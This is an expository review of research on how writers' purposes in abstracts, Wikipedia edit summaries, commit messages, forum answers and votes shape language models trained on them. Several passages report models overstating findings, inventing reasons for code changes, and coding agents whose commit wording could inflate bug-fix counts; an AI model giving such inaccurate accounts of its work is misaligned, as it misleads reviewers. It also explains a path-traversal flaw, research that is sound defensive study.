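Medical researchers have studied self-promotion in abstracts as *spin*, which means reporting that claims more benefit for a treatment than the evidence supports. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 analysis in which Boutron and colleagues found spin in about 60 percent of abstracts for trials whose main result was not statistically significant.

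In a later study, Boutron and colleagues rewrote 30 abstracts from cancer trials to remove the spin. In one trial of two breast cancer treatments, the disease took a median of 5.4 months to progress with treatment A and 3.4 months with the other, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Boutron and colleagues changed the abstract's description of treatment A from "at least as effective" to "not more effective".

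Yun and colleagues gave these pairs to 22 models and had them rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin had raised the ratings of human experts in the earlier study by 0.71 points, and it raised every model's ratings by more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 97 percent accurate at judging whether an abstract contained spin, but spin still swayed its ratings more than the experts'.

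The models also passed spin on to readers. Yun and colleagues asked them to rewrite each abstract in plain language, then asked three models to rate the treatments from the rewrites alone. Ratings of benefit were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because spin also sways the models that did the rating.

In this experiment, the author's spin entered the output through the source text. A model that had never seen a spun abstract in training would also repeat the spin if it summarized faithfully, so the experiment cannot show that training on abstracts teaches models to spin. Evidence for that would have to come from models that make stronger claims than the source does.

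### Broader claims than the source makes

Models strengthen claims when they summarize research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarized. They called a conclusion generalized if it described whole categories of people or things without a quantifier, used the present tense for results, or recommended an action. For example, one abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at certain weekly doses, had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

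Of 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 20 had a generalized conclusion. When the models were simply asked for a summary, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries had one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of Llama 3.3's. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion.

In NEJM Journal Watch, specialists summarize new research for other doctors. Their summaries of 100 full medical articles did not draw significantly broader conclusions than the articles did. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. The specialists were summarizing other people's work for readers who might act on it, so their purpose was close to the intended task. Peters and Chin-Yee caution that university press officers, who have more reason to promote the research, might have done worse.

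They suggest two possible causes without testing either. Models may have learned the tendency from scientific writing, since other studies have found that researchers often generalize beyond their evidence. Or the tendency may come from training on human ratings, if raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers.

Their data offer some support for the first explanation. The full set of 200 abstracts included 100 from general science and psychology journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Of the 108 abstracts with generalized conclusions, only 20 were medical, so the other 88 came from these journals. A model that learned from both kinds of abstract might well carry the broader style over into medicine, where journals favor the past tense and cautious claims. But textbooks, news stories and advertisements also state findings broadly, so the model need not have learned the style from abstracts.

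The differences between models are harder to explain this way. Claude 2 produced 19 generalized conclusions from the medical abstracts, about as many as the abstracts themselves contained, and Llama 2 produced 51 compared with Llama 3.3's 89. All of these models were presumably trained on many abstracts, so if abstracts alone caused the habit, it should be more even across models. Later training or other differences between them probably matter a great deal. Randomness in the output matters too. When the researchers set models to always pick the most likely token, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 percent lower than at a common setting that allows more variety.

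The follow-up study *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) suggests how scientists' purposes might still matter. It gave 432 people and two newer models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, differently worded versions of 18 research conclusions. Laypeople found unquantified claims such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still.

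Peters and colleagues had expected scientists to read such claims more narrowly, partly because scientists share background knowledge with the people who write them. An author writing for colleagues can leave out limits that those colleagues will supply. A model trained on the sentence gets only the words, so the missing limits would be another kind of hidden context. The study compared ratings and did not trace them to any training text, so this explanation is possible but untested.

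## Edit summaries and commit messages written for reviewers

Wikipedia editors and programmers also write for colleagues who share their background. When they change an article or a program, they attach a short note. The note rarely has to describe the change in full, because a colleague can open the change itself to see the details. Writers may use the note to tell a reviewer whether the change needs attention or to argue for keeping it, and sometimes they write one reluctantly, only because it is expected.

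Edit summaries written for other editors often describe the edit incompletely. An editor making a routine change can write "ce", which other editors read as "copy-edit". An editor who expects an objection cites a rule. An editor in a hurry picks a canned summary such as "Fixed typo", which, as Šakota and colleagues note, often doesn't match the edit precisely. In August 2023, 46 percent of all edits to the English Wikipedia and 74 percent of those by anonymous editors had no summary.

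Programmers save their work in *commits*, sets of changes that a system such as Git records together with a *commit message*. In *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022), Tian, Zhang and colleagues point out that in long-lived projects such as Linux, these messages may be the only record of why a change was made once the original programmers have left. But programmers often lack the time or motivation to write good messages, and the people who need them most may not join the project until years later.

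### What Wikipedia editors leave out

Šakota and colleagues examined the summaries of 100 edits from August 2023, 25 from each of four levels of editor experience. Two of the researchers judged every summary. In the table, the lower figure counts the edits that both marked, and the higher figure counts those that at least one marked.

| Judgment | Percentage of edits |
|---|---|
| The summary says what changed | 75–86 |
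| The summary says why | 26–46 |
| The summary is misleading | 23–46 |
| The edit alone reveals what changed | 96–99 |
| The edit alone reveals why | 8–28 |

Most of the misleading summaries were too vague or covered only part of the edit. They were more common among anonymous editors (40 to 64 percent) than among editors with over 1,000 edits (12 to 32 percent). But the most experienced editors gave reasons no more often than newcomers. They may have left out reasons they expected colleagues to guess, although 25 edits per group is too few to be sure.

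On average, the two coders found a reason in 36 summaries and judged that the edit alone revealed the reason in 18 of them. By these judgments, at least half of the stated reasons came from context that the edit didn't show, such as a new source or an event in the news. This estimate is rough because the coders often disagreed about which reasons a reader could infer.

### Replacing editors' summaries in training

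To test whether cleaner targets would help, Šakota and colleagues trained five versions of Edisum, a small model with about 220 million parameters. They used 100,000 examples for each version, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent had summaries written by GPT-3.5. They instructed GPT-3.5 to summarize edits that had no summary, describing only what had changed.

Three students then picked the best and worst of four summaries for each of 99 edits. They picked GPT-4's summaries as best most often and as worst least often, and the reverse was true for the version trained only on editors' summaries. Summaries from the version trained only on model-written summaries roughly tied with the editors' own, ranking above them on 22 edits and below them on 24.

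Flaws in the editors' summaries cannot fully explain the last place, because a model that imitated the editors perfectly would have tied with them. Šakota and colleagues think the editors' summaries were hard to learn from because they were varied and contained Wikipedia tags. On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, the version trained without any editors' summaries came closer to those summaries than the version trained only on them.

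The experiment changed the writer, the instructions and the variety of the text at once, so it does not isolate the effect of purpose. The students' guidelines favored full coverage and discouraged uncommon abbreviations. A patroller scanning a long list of edits may prefer shorthand to a full sentence, but Šakota and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on synthetic summaries probably won't learn the editors' shorthand.

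### What programmers leave out

Tian and colleagues define a good commit message as one that describes what changed and why, and about 93 percent of the developers they surveyed agreed. They classified 1,597 messages from five popular Java projects. On average, 56 percent met the standard, 28 percent lacked only the reason, 12 percent lacked only a description of the change, and about 4 percent lacked both. The share of good messages ranged from about 42 percent in one project to 82 percent in another.

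This standard is lenient for a training target. The coders counted a link to a bug report as a reason, which a colleague can follow but a model that sees only the code change cannot. They also did not require a reason in messages such as "fix typo a->an", where it is obvious. Some of the reasons also depend on a project's history. One programmer added a test because an earlier commit had changed the code, "but unfortunately the test was not part of the commit".

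Dataset builders collected commit messages with little regard for their content. *CommitBench* (Schall, Czinczoll and de Melo, 2024) reports that Liu and colleagues found about 16 percent of the messages in CommitGen, an early and widely used set of Java commits, to be trivial or written by bots. Such messages are easy to predict, which probably inflated scores. Schall and colleagues trained and tested the original CommitGen model on the dataset with and without these messages. Its score on BLEU, a measure of word overlap similar to ROUGE, was 37.5 out of 100 with them and 14.5 without them.

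MCMD, a larger dataset, contains about 2.25 million commits from 500 popular projects. Schall and colleagues trained one model on Java commits from MCMD and another of the same kind on Java commits from their own dataset, which leaves out very short messages. For one change, the programmer had written "modify the testcase". The model trained on MCMD wrote "modify the codec", and the other wrote "Correctly reset the reader index in PlainTextMessageCodec". The other model's message is far more useful, but the MCMD model's would score higher because it looks more like the programmer's. This is only one example, but Schall and colleagues say models trained on MCMD often wrote short, uninformative messages.

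Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models*, ran into the same problem in a pilot study of 1,132 commits from the MCMD dataset. On measures of word overlap, GPT-3.5 did not beat RACE, a system trained on such commits. The researchers then read the cases in which GPT-3.5 had scored less than half as well as RACE. Many of the programmers' messages left out what had changed or why, and GPT-3.5's messages included both more often.

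Those cases were not a random sample, since GPT-3.5 would tend to score worst where the programmer's message contained unusually little information. The researchers then got firmer evidence by repeating the comparison on 4,000 commits selected because their messages contained both elements. GPT-3.5 now averaged 26.2 on BLEU, compared with 19.9 for RACE, so which system looked better depended on the choice of human messages.

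People who compare the messages directly also tend to prefer the ones written by models. In *Using Large Language Models for Commit Message Generation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) chose the best of eight messages for each of 366 code changes, without knowing who or what had written them. They picked the programmer's message 13.1 percent of the time and one from either of two Llama 2 versions or ChatGPT 78 percent of the time.

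Two of the researchers acted as judges and chose the message that best fitted the code. That test favors messages that describe what the code shows over messages that give a reason the code doesn't show. For one change, the programmer wrote "Fixing mongo storage provider name", which implies that something had been wrong. The judges preferred ChatGPT's "Set default value for name in MongoDBStorageProvider", which describes the change more precisely but no longer suggests there was a fault.

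### Reasons the model cannot see

A model trained on edit summaries and commit messages has to produce reasons that are often missing from its input, so it guesses them, as the XSum models guessed first names and dates.

One of Edisum's summaries is a clear case of carry-over. An editor had removed the word "however" from an article, explaining that it didn't make sense there. The version of Edisum trained only on editors' summaries described the word as "deprecated, ambiguous" and cited "MOS:RELTIME", which is Wikipedia's advice on words that go out of date, such as "recently", and doesn't apply to "however". Editors cite rules to justify their edits to other editors, and the model copied the form of such a justification without a rule that applied.

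Šakota and colleagues also checked the reasons in 50 summaries each from editors, GPT-4 and the version of Edisum trained only on model-written text. Their percentages work out to the following counts:

| Writer | Correct reason | Wrong reason | No reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 26 | 1 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 3 | 26 |
| Edisum, trained on model-written summaries | 15 | 5 | 30 |

The counts are small, and the researchers chose the summaries to include winners and losers from the students' ranking, so the counts do not give typical error rates. Still, a quarter of the reasons that Edisum gave were wrong. The instructions for generating its training text asked only for what changed, but GPT-3.5 often added a reason anyway, so replacing the human writers did not keep reasons out of the training text.

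Some programming conventions call for a reason in every commit message. One, from the AngularJS project, starts each message with a type, such as "fix" or "feat" (a new feature), and the part of the program affected. In *KADEL*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 2.28 percent of MCMD's messages follow this convention. They trained a model on JavaScript messages that do, teaching it to write the type and the affected part before the description. Its BLEU score for the description rose from 22.3 to 27.7. Supplying the type and affected part as input made no difference.

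To use the rest of MCMD, Tao and colleagues had a second model guess the missing labels, which it did with 70 to 77 percent accuracy in tests on JavaScript messages. They gave less weight to examples that looked wrong and trained the final system, KADEL, on the result. Raters scored how well messages covered the important information on a scale from 0 to 4, giving KADEL 2.10 and the better of two earlier systems 0.95. Without the labels, KADEL scored 1.69, so the labels accounted for less than half of the gain.

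The labels can also give a false reason for a change. In one commit, a programmer switched to a different software library "for better perf[ormance]". KADEL labeled the change "refactor", which means a reorganization of code, and described it as "Clean up imports". Tao and colleagues consider the label close to the programmer's reason, but the convention has a separate label for performance, and someone looking for the cause of a speed-up would miss this commit. For another change, an earlier system wrote "Merge pull request", the standard opening of the message that GitHub creates when a project accepts a contribution. That phrase comes from project administration and doesn't describe what the change did.

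General models also invent reasons for changes. Xue and colleagues give the example of a change that adds the waiting time to an error message. One model they tested wrote that the change was meant "to prevent" the error, although the new code still raises it. When 16 developers rated messages from 1 to 3, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.59 for saying what had changed and 2.20 for saying why. The other three general models and RACE also scored lower on why than on what. Xue and colleagues attribute the lower scores to missing context, since the models saw only a fragment of each program.

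Some automatic measures may reward invented reasons. Tian and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize messages that state both what changed and why, and Schall and colleagues used it to score their models. The classifier doesn't use the code, so a false reason can count as much as a true one. On CommitBench, it passed 74 percent of the messages from a small T5 model and 63 percent of those from a version almost four times as large, although the larger version's messages were closer to those the programmers wrote.

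Researchers have begun to test whether text about a code change matches the code. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025) is a benchmark for detecting commit messages that are inconsistent with their changes. *HalluJudge* (2026) checks model-written review comments for similar errors, such as a warning about a database attack when the change doesn't touch any database query. Comparing text with the code can catch that warning, but not a plausible reason for the change that differs from the programmer's actual reason.

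### Edits labeled by the words in their summaries

Researchers also use edit summaries to label edits. For *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019), Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues collected 423,823 Wikipedia edits from 2004 to 2019 whose summaries appealed to the site's policy of writing from a neutral point of view. They filtered out changes such as spelling corrections. The resulting Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus contains about 180,000 pairs of sentences, labeled "biased" before the edit and "neutral" after it.

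In one pair, an editor changed "the deepest game in the world" to "one of the deepest games in the world". In another, "Arab militants" became "Arab forces". The labels depend on how editors described their own changes, and an editor in a dispute has reason to call a change neutral. Pryzant and colleagues classified 500 pairs by hand and labeled only 5.6 percent as noise. This suggests that most of the edits concerned loaded language, but it doesn't show that other editors would have accepted every new version as neutral.

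Pryzant and colleagues trained models on edits that changed or removed a single word. Their best model reproduced the editor's exact version 45.8 percent of the time. A simpler system that deleted the word it scored as most biased did so 38.2 percent of the time, so much of the task was finding a word to cut. They also applied their models to news headlines and political speeches, where an encyclopedia's caution may not fit. One model changed "exposed as an unprincipled politician" to "described as an unprincipled politician", which would understate the story if the article had proved the charge.

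In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested whether general models could apply the same policy without special training. Given equal numbers of "biased" and "neutral" sentences from the corpus, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium reached at best 64 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding the policy's text to the prompt made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 called too many sentences biased, and Mistral-Medium called too few biased.

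The low accuracy may reflect the labels as well as the models. A sentence is labeled "neutral" because a single editor's revision produced it, and another editor might still object to it. In an earlier study that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, people asked to find the biased word in such edits succeeded only 37 percent of the time.

When GPT-4 rewrote biased sentences, it removed 79 percent of the words that Wikipedia editors had removed. But it also made many other changes, despite instructions to change as little as possible. It added more than it removed, while the editors removed more than they added. Paid raters judged its versions more neutral than the editors' 70 percent of the time, but they only had to read the sentences. A Wikipedia editor would also have to check every addition. GPT-4 had therefore not picked up the editors' habit of making small changes that colleagues can check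 quickly, though it would have been useful here.

### Commit messages from coding agents

As of 2026, coding agents, AI systems that change software largely on their own, write many commit messages. *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of their work on GitHub, includes 88,576 commits from projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. An agent is better placed to explain a change than the earlier message generators were, because it makes the change itself, often in response to a request that gives the reason. Its input then contains much of the hidden context.

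Commit messages from AI agents still vary in quality. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), 70.4 percent of 2,823 messages from agents counted as high quality, but only 31.3 percent of those from OpenAI's Codex did. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that most agents wrote worse messages for new features and bug fixes, which colleagues often need explained, than for documentation and tests.

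Neither study found that better messages made projects much more likely to accept a change. In the security study, the acceptance rate was slightly higher for changes with low-quality messages. Reviewers can read the code, after all, and the people who need the explanation may not read it until later. So training that rewarded agents only for getting changes accepted would do little to improve their messages.

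Some agents also identify themselves in their commits. According to *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), Claude Code appears as a co-author in commit messages, while other agents commit under their own accounts. Dataset builders can use these marks to separate agents' messages from people's, but some agents leave only indirect signs, such as a branch name.

Researchers still infer a change's purpose from the wording of its commit message. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, counts how many commits by AI coding agents contain words associated with bug fixes. It concludes that agents that commit directly to projects do a disproportionate amount of maintenance and repair. That may be right, but an agent that has learned to begin its messages with "fix" would raise the count even when its changes fixed no bugs.

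## Forum answers written for an asker and an audience

People who answer on a forum write for both the person who asked and other readers. They may want to help, show what they know, amuse onlookers, correct another answer or illustrate a single point. Someone who wants a model to answer from documents, or to write code for real use, shares only some of these aims.

### Why people answer

Most answerers say they want to help or to learn. Oh (2010), in *Answerers' Motivations and Strategies for Providing Information and Social Support*, surveyed people who answered health questions on Yahoo! Answers. Altruism was the strongest motive, followed closely by enjoyment and a sense of competence. Altruism and learning both rank high in *Questions in, knowledge in?*, about the South Korean site Naver, and in Choi, Munoz and colleagues' study of the learning site Brainly.

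Answerers also care about their standing. The programming forum Stack Overflow gives them 10 points for each upvote on an answer and 15 if the asker accepts it. Recruiters often look at Stack Overflow profiles, according to *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (2018), so the votes that model developers later reused as training labels could also help someone get a job. In a survey of 70 users for *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (2020), 87 percent said they took part to increase their knowledge, 69 percent to contribute to the community and 50 percent to raise their reputation score. One person interviewed about Quora for *Who is Authoritative?* (2012) made a special effort when the question came from someone they thought worth impressing.

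Others want to correct errors. A post on the forum MetaFilter, *Academic study* (2011), summarizes research in which people who answered health questions mentioned correcting wrong medical information and boredom among their reasons.

People may underreport a wish for status in surveys, because helping others is a more flattering reason to give. *How founder motivations, goals, and actions influence early trajectories of online communities* (2024) cites a study of Reddit in which how much people contributed was associated with social and status-seeking motives, but not with exchanging information or seeking entertainment. None of this research connects motives to particular wording, so inferring the purpose of a phrase takes some guesswork.

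### Answers that ignore their documents

The ELI5 dataset pairs each forum answer with web pages that the answer's writer never saw. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested whether a model trained on such pairs uses its documents. Their system retrieved seven Wikipedia passages for each question and learned to write the forum answer from the question and the passages. It ranked first on the public ELI5 leaderboard.

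The researchers then gave the trained model random Wikipedia passages instead of relevant ones, and volunteers compared the two sets of answers. When the model sampled only from the more likely tokens, volunteers preferred the answers written with relevant passages 40 percent of the time and those written with random passages 33 percent. When it sampled more widely, they preferred the answers written with random passages, 37 percent to 31. They had no preference in the remaining cases. Using random passages also hardly changed the ROUGE scores.

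Poor search results do not fully explain this. The system's top result matched the article that human annotators had chosen for only about one question in ten, but relevant passages made little difference even for those questions.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that the forum answers had too little in common with the passages, which encouraged the model to ignore the passages. People on Reddit could write from memory or from their own sources. That would fit Oh's finding that health answerers drew mostly on their own knowledge and experience.

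They also suggest that the model did not need the passages because it had already seen the answers. Three raters compared each of 300 validation questions, which the researchers had kept out of training, with the seven most similar training questions. At least 81 percent of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, so the model could reuse what it had learned from an answer to the same question.

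The training results suggest that people wrote their answers without the documents. Adding the passages lowered the model's perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token) from 18.1 to 17.8, a drop in loss of less than 0.02 per token, so the passages barely helped predict what people had written. But they would also have helped little if the model had already learned the answers.

The model's ROUGE score was slightly higher on questions without a paraphrase in the training set than on questions with one, 24.8 compared with 24.3. If overlap were the main reason, it should have been lower. This is only weak evidence against overlap, because just 53 questions lacked a paraphrase, and each of those still had a training question on a similar topic. ROUGE is also a poor measure here, since repeating the question five times without answering it scored 20.0 on the full validation set.

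The two explanations probably cover different parts of the result. Before training on ELI5, the model had read only books published before 1919, yet afterward it could discuss shielding electronics from solar flares. It must have learned much of this from the ELI5 answers, and overlap made that knowledge more useful in the test. This explains how the model managed without documents. It had little reason to learn to use them because of the way people wrote their answers. Retraining on ELI5 without the paraphrased questions would show how much each explanation matters.

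### An answer about boats

Krishna and colleagues print their model's answer to the question of why almost all boats are white. It starts sensibly, with the claim that white paint is cheap and easy to clean, but later it reads as if the model were taking part in a discussion. The table lists the forum habits in the answer and the purpose each one probably served.

| In the model's answer | Likely purpose on the forum | Problem in the model's answer |
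|---|---|---|
| "Edit: I forgot to mention" | Tell returning readers what the writer added after posting | The model never went back to edit anything |
| Agreement with "the other answers" | Credit rivals and join the discussion | There are no other answers |
| "those are the ones I know of", twice | Admit gaps before someone else points them out | The system's job was to use documents, not to report what it knew |
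| An aside about being a pirate | Amuse onlookers | It does not explain the color |

These are clear cases of carry-over. The first two depend on context the model didn't see, as does a radiologist's "unchanged since the previous scan". People on Reddit can read the existing answers before they write, and Krishna and colleagues note that they may want to add a different perspective, but the model saw only the question and the passages.

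A filter like the one Stiennon and colleagues used on TL;DRs could catch the word "Edit", but it would miss the pirate joke.

Some of the answer's faults are unrelated to the forum and look like a small model's failure to write coherently. For example, the model wrote that many boats have an "airbreathing function", and it introduced two points in a row with "lastly".

Nobody counted how often such forum habits appeared across the model's answers, but there is some broader evidence that the style carried over. Volunteers who compared the model's answers with human ones said that both were often fluent and similar in style, but that one of them eventually drifted off topic. When the system kept to likelier tokens, they preferred the human answer 68 percent of the time and the model's 14 percent. Yet the model's answers had the higher ROUGE score, 24.4 against 21.2 for the human answers. A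 model could therefore score well by sounding like the forum without answering the question well.

### Commissioned answers to the same kind of question

In 2021, OpenAI trained its WebGPT system on answers that people wrote to train it. Paid demonstrators took questions, mostly from ELI5, searched the web, collected quotations and wrote answers that cited them. Unlike the Reddit users, they based their answers on the documents included in the training data. OpenAI then used people's comparisons of answers to improve the system.

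Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time, and to the demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time. OpenAI removed the citations before the comparison with Reddit so that raters could not favor the model's answers for having them.

This reversed Krishna and colleagues' result from earlier the same year, but the change of training targets was only one possible reason. WebGPT's largest model had 175 billion parameters, compared with 486 million for theirs, and it also learned from human feedback. The raters were also not the audience the Reddit users were writing for. A joke or a reply to another user can earn votes in a discussion but seem out of place to someone reading the answer alone.

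### Simple explanations for advanced readers

Users of ELI5 try to keep their explanations simple, which suits a beginner better than an expert. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 could adjust its explanations to the reader. They had it answer each of 400 "why" questions three times, once each for readers with an elementary, high-school and graduate education. Three people then judged the level of each explanation without knowing which level it was written for.

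The majority judgment matched the intended level only about half the time. For 40 of the questions, the researchers also found explanations on websites for each level, and 79 percent of these matched the intended level. They took the elementary explanations from ELI5 itself, where users already write for the same purpose as the intended task, and this may have helped the human explanations do well.

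The judges considered some of GPT-4's explanations for high-school or graduate readers elementary. The questions behind these explanations were significantly more similar to ELI5 questions than the other questions were. Joshi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may associate such questions with simple answers and so oversimplify even when the prompt asks for something more advanced. If so, the simple style that ELI5 users want has carried over to answers for readers who asked for more detail.

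The correlation fits this explanation but does not establish it. People may ask certain kinds of questions on ELI5, such as ones about everyday things, and the answers may seem elementary whoever writes them. Joshi and colleagues did not examine GPT-4's training data, so they could not check what it had learned from the forum.

The explanations from websites offer a partial check. If judges also found the graduate-level website explanations too simple when the question resembled one on ELI5, the cause would more likely be the kind of question than GPT-4's training. But forty questions may be too few to tell. A stronger test would be to train the same model with and without ELI5 and ask both versions for graduate-level explanations.

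### Code that illustrates a point

A programmer who answers a question on Stack Overflow usually wants to help one person solve a specific problem. A few lines of code can be enough, because the asker has the rest of the program. Safety checks are easy to leave out because they lengthen the code and distract from the solution.

The code contains some evidence of this. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) describes an audit in which Campos and colleagues ran an automatic checker on 336,643 JavaScript snippets from 2018. It found about 720,000 uses of names that the snippets never defined. Web browsers may supply some of these names, but many probably belonged to the asker's own program.

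*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (Rashidi, 2026) compared 117 Stack Overflow snippets with 411 that nine open-weight models wrote for security-sensitive tasks. The human snippets averaged 14 lines, and the models' snippets averaged 50. The human snippets often depended on a surrounding program, while the models had instructions to write a complete solution.

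How many snippets are insecure depends on the language and the date. Jallow and Bugiel repeated six earlier studies with newer copies of the site, and the results of four changed substantially:

- **Python:** The share of questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1 percent in the 2018 data to 4.9 percent in the 2022 data. The number of snippets that met the study's selection rules also fell by more than half, so the two samples may not be fully comparable.
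- **C and C++:** The share of snippets with a known type of weakness rose from 1.6 to 3.2 percent between 2018 and 2022. Part of the rise may come from a newer version of the scanning tool.
- **Java encryption code:** Of 687 snippets that an earlier study had labeled insecure in 2016, users had fixed only nine by 2023.

A model's exposure to insecure code therefore depends partly on when its developers copied the site. Old answers can also stay up long after programming practice has changed. One Stack Overflow answer that Rashidi prints ends with a command in a form that only works in Python 2, which its developers stopped supporting in 2020.

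### Whether models repeat the flaws

Models have dropped some of the best-known flaws. The table gives the percentage of relevant snippets in which Rashidi's program found each pattern.

| Pattern | Stack Overflow | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Weak method of protecting stored passwords | 17 | 0 |
| Strong method of protecting stored passwords | 17 | 100 |
| User's text pasted straight into a database query | 12 | 0 |
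| Any website allowed to use the service | 25 | 32 |
| User's text passed to the system's command line | 14 | 42 |
| Secret login key written into the code | 0 | 36 |

The human percentages come from very few snippets. Only six concerned passwords, so 17 percent means one snippet. The program also searched for patterns in the text without running the code. Rashidi writes in the discussion that people allowed access from any website more often than models did, but models did so more often in the counts.

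Still, the models used strong password protection in every case, which shows that they don't necessarily repeat an old forum habit. Plenty of newer text warns against weak protection, and Rashidi thinks the models learned the current consensus from it.

The secret keys are harder to explain. One model wrote "your-secret-key" in its program, with a comment about using a safer method in production. People often write examples this way, expecting readers to put in their own values. A Stack Overflow answer in the same study uses "your tenant id" as a placeholder. The models could have learned the convention from such answers, although none of the Stack Overflow snippets contained a secret login key. Rashidi blames the request for a complete program, which leads models to fill in details that a short forum answer would omit. Either way, the placeholder is dangerous if someone uses the program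 without replacing it.

Models are more likely to repeat a flaw that programmers fail to recognize. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025) traced a short JavaScript program that sends files to visitors over the web. It adds the address a visitor requests to the name of a public folder, then sends whatever file it finds there. In a file address, "../" means "go up one folder", so an attacker can repeat it to leave the public folder and read private files.

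The oldest copy the researchers found was posted in 2010 on GitHub's site for sharing snippets. A programmer pointed out the flaw in 2012. Others did so in 2014 and 2018, but each time someone replied that the code was safe. People who tested it had probably used a web browser, which normally removes "../" before sending the request. The code spread to Stack Overflow and to programming courses, and the researchers confirmed they could exploit the flaw in 1,756 projects on GitHub.

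They then asked popular chatbots to write a file server without outside code libraries, and 76 of the 80 resulting programs had the flaw. When they asked the chatbots to make these programs secure, 42 were still vulnerable. When they asked for a secure program from the start, 56 of 80 were vulnerable.

Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had learned the flawed pattern, but could not tell whether GitHub projects or programming advice had contributed more. The chatbots might also have made the mistake without seeing this code, because the simplest way to write such a server has the flaw. The people who defended the code sincerely believed it was safe, so the error is more like the superstition about broken mirrors than like carry-over. The first version may have had no check because the example was meant to be short, but nobody added one for so long because people believed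 the code was safe.

Rashidi's newer models also often failed to fix this type of flaw. They fixed 27 of 28 short programs that pasted a user's text into a database query, but only 6 of 13 that let users reach files outside the intended folder. The standard repair for the database flaw replaces existing code, while repairing the file flaw requires adding a check.

Forum users also tend to answer only the question they are asked. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stack Overflow user who asked why extra characters were appearing at the end of web addresses. The user's code also turned off the check that a website is genuine. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all solved the extra-characters problem, but none mentioned the disabled check.

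Sajadi and colleagues gave the three models 300 Stack Overflow questions that contained insecure code but did not ask about security. On average, the models warned about the security problem in 30 percent of cases where forum users had pointed it out, and in 13.7 percent where they had not. The models may have learned from the users' warnings, but the flaws that users noticed may also have been more obvious. The researchers had also rewritten the code in the second group so that the models would be less likely to recognize it, which may have made the flaws harder to spot.

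The models could have learned to answer only the question asked from forums or from training to follow instructions, and the low warning rates do not show which. The models could apparently detect some of the flaws they left out. In a trial with 50 of the questions, adding a short request such as "Address security vulnerabilities" led to more warnings, though some flaws still went unmentioned.

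## Votes, accepted answers and reverts used as preference labels

Developers have trained reward models on readers' reactions to forum answers, such as votes, so the voters' purposes matter as well as the writers'. Someone may upvote an answer because they found it useful, found it funny, agreed with it, saw it first or noticed that others liked it, but the resulting preference label records only which answer got more votes.

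The judgments behind these labels differ by site. On Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, readers vote for answers they find helpful, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Reddit users vote for what they like. Wikipedia editors express a preference when they *revert* a change, restoring the earlier version of the text.

### How votes and reverts become labels

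Reward models need many comparisons, and paid raters are expensive. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) therefore trained models first on millions of comparisons from public sites, then on a small set of labels for a particular task.

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (Askell et al., 2021) used votes and accepted answers on Stack Exchange as preference labels. Each answer got a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. Answers with a negative vote total got −1. Each training pair consisted of two answers to the same question with different scores, with the higher-scoring one labeled as better. This produced 5.8 million training pairs.

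An answer with 7 upvotes scores 3, and so does an accepted answer with 3 upvotes, so the two cannot form a preference pair. The asker's acceptance raises an answer's score roughly as much as doubling its upvotes would. Since only the order of the two scores matters, the main effect of the logarithm and the rounding is to discard pairs with similar vote counts. For example, answers with 100 and 150 upvotes both score 7.

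For Reddit, the researchers paired comment threads under the same post that differed only in the last comment, and labeled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. The 1.1 million pairs came from forums they considered high quality. These ranged from AskHistorians to Showerthoughts, where people share amusing observations, so a "better" comment might be well researched or funny.

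Wikipedia edits with summaries that described them as reverting "suspected vandalism" supplied 1.4 million preference pairs, with the restored section labeled better and the vandalized section worse. An editor who reverts vandalism judges only that the old version is preferable to the damage, so these labels provide little information about what makes writing good.

### What the extra training gained

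Askell and colleagues tested the method on summary comparisons made by Stiennon and colleagues' raters, on choosing the right continuation of a text, and on five sets of moral judgments. With only 500 labeled pairs from the new task, the extra training clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about 1 billion parameters, but not for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still gained, but less.

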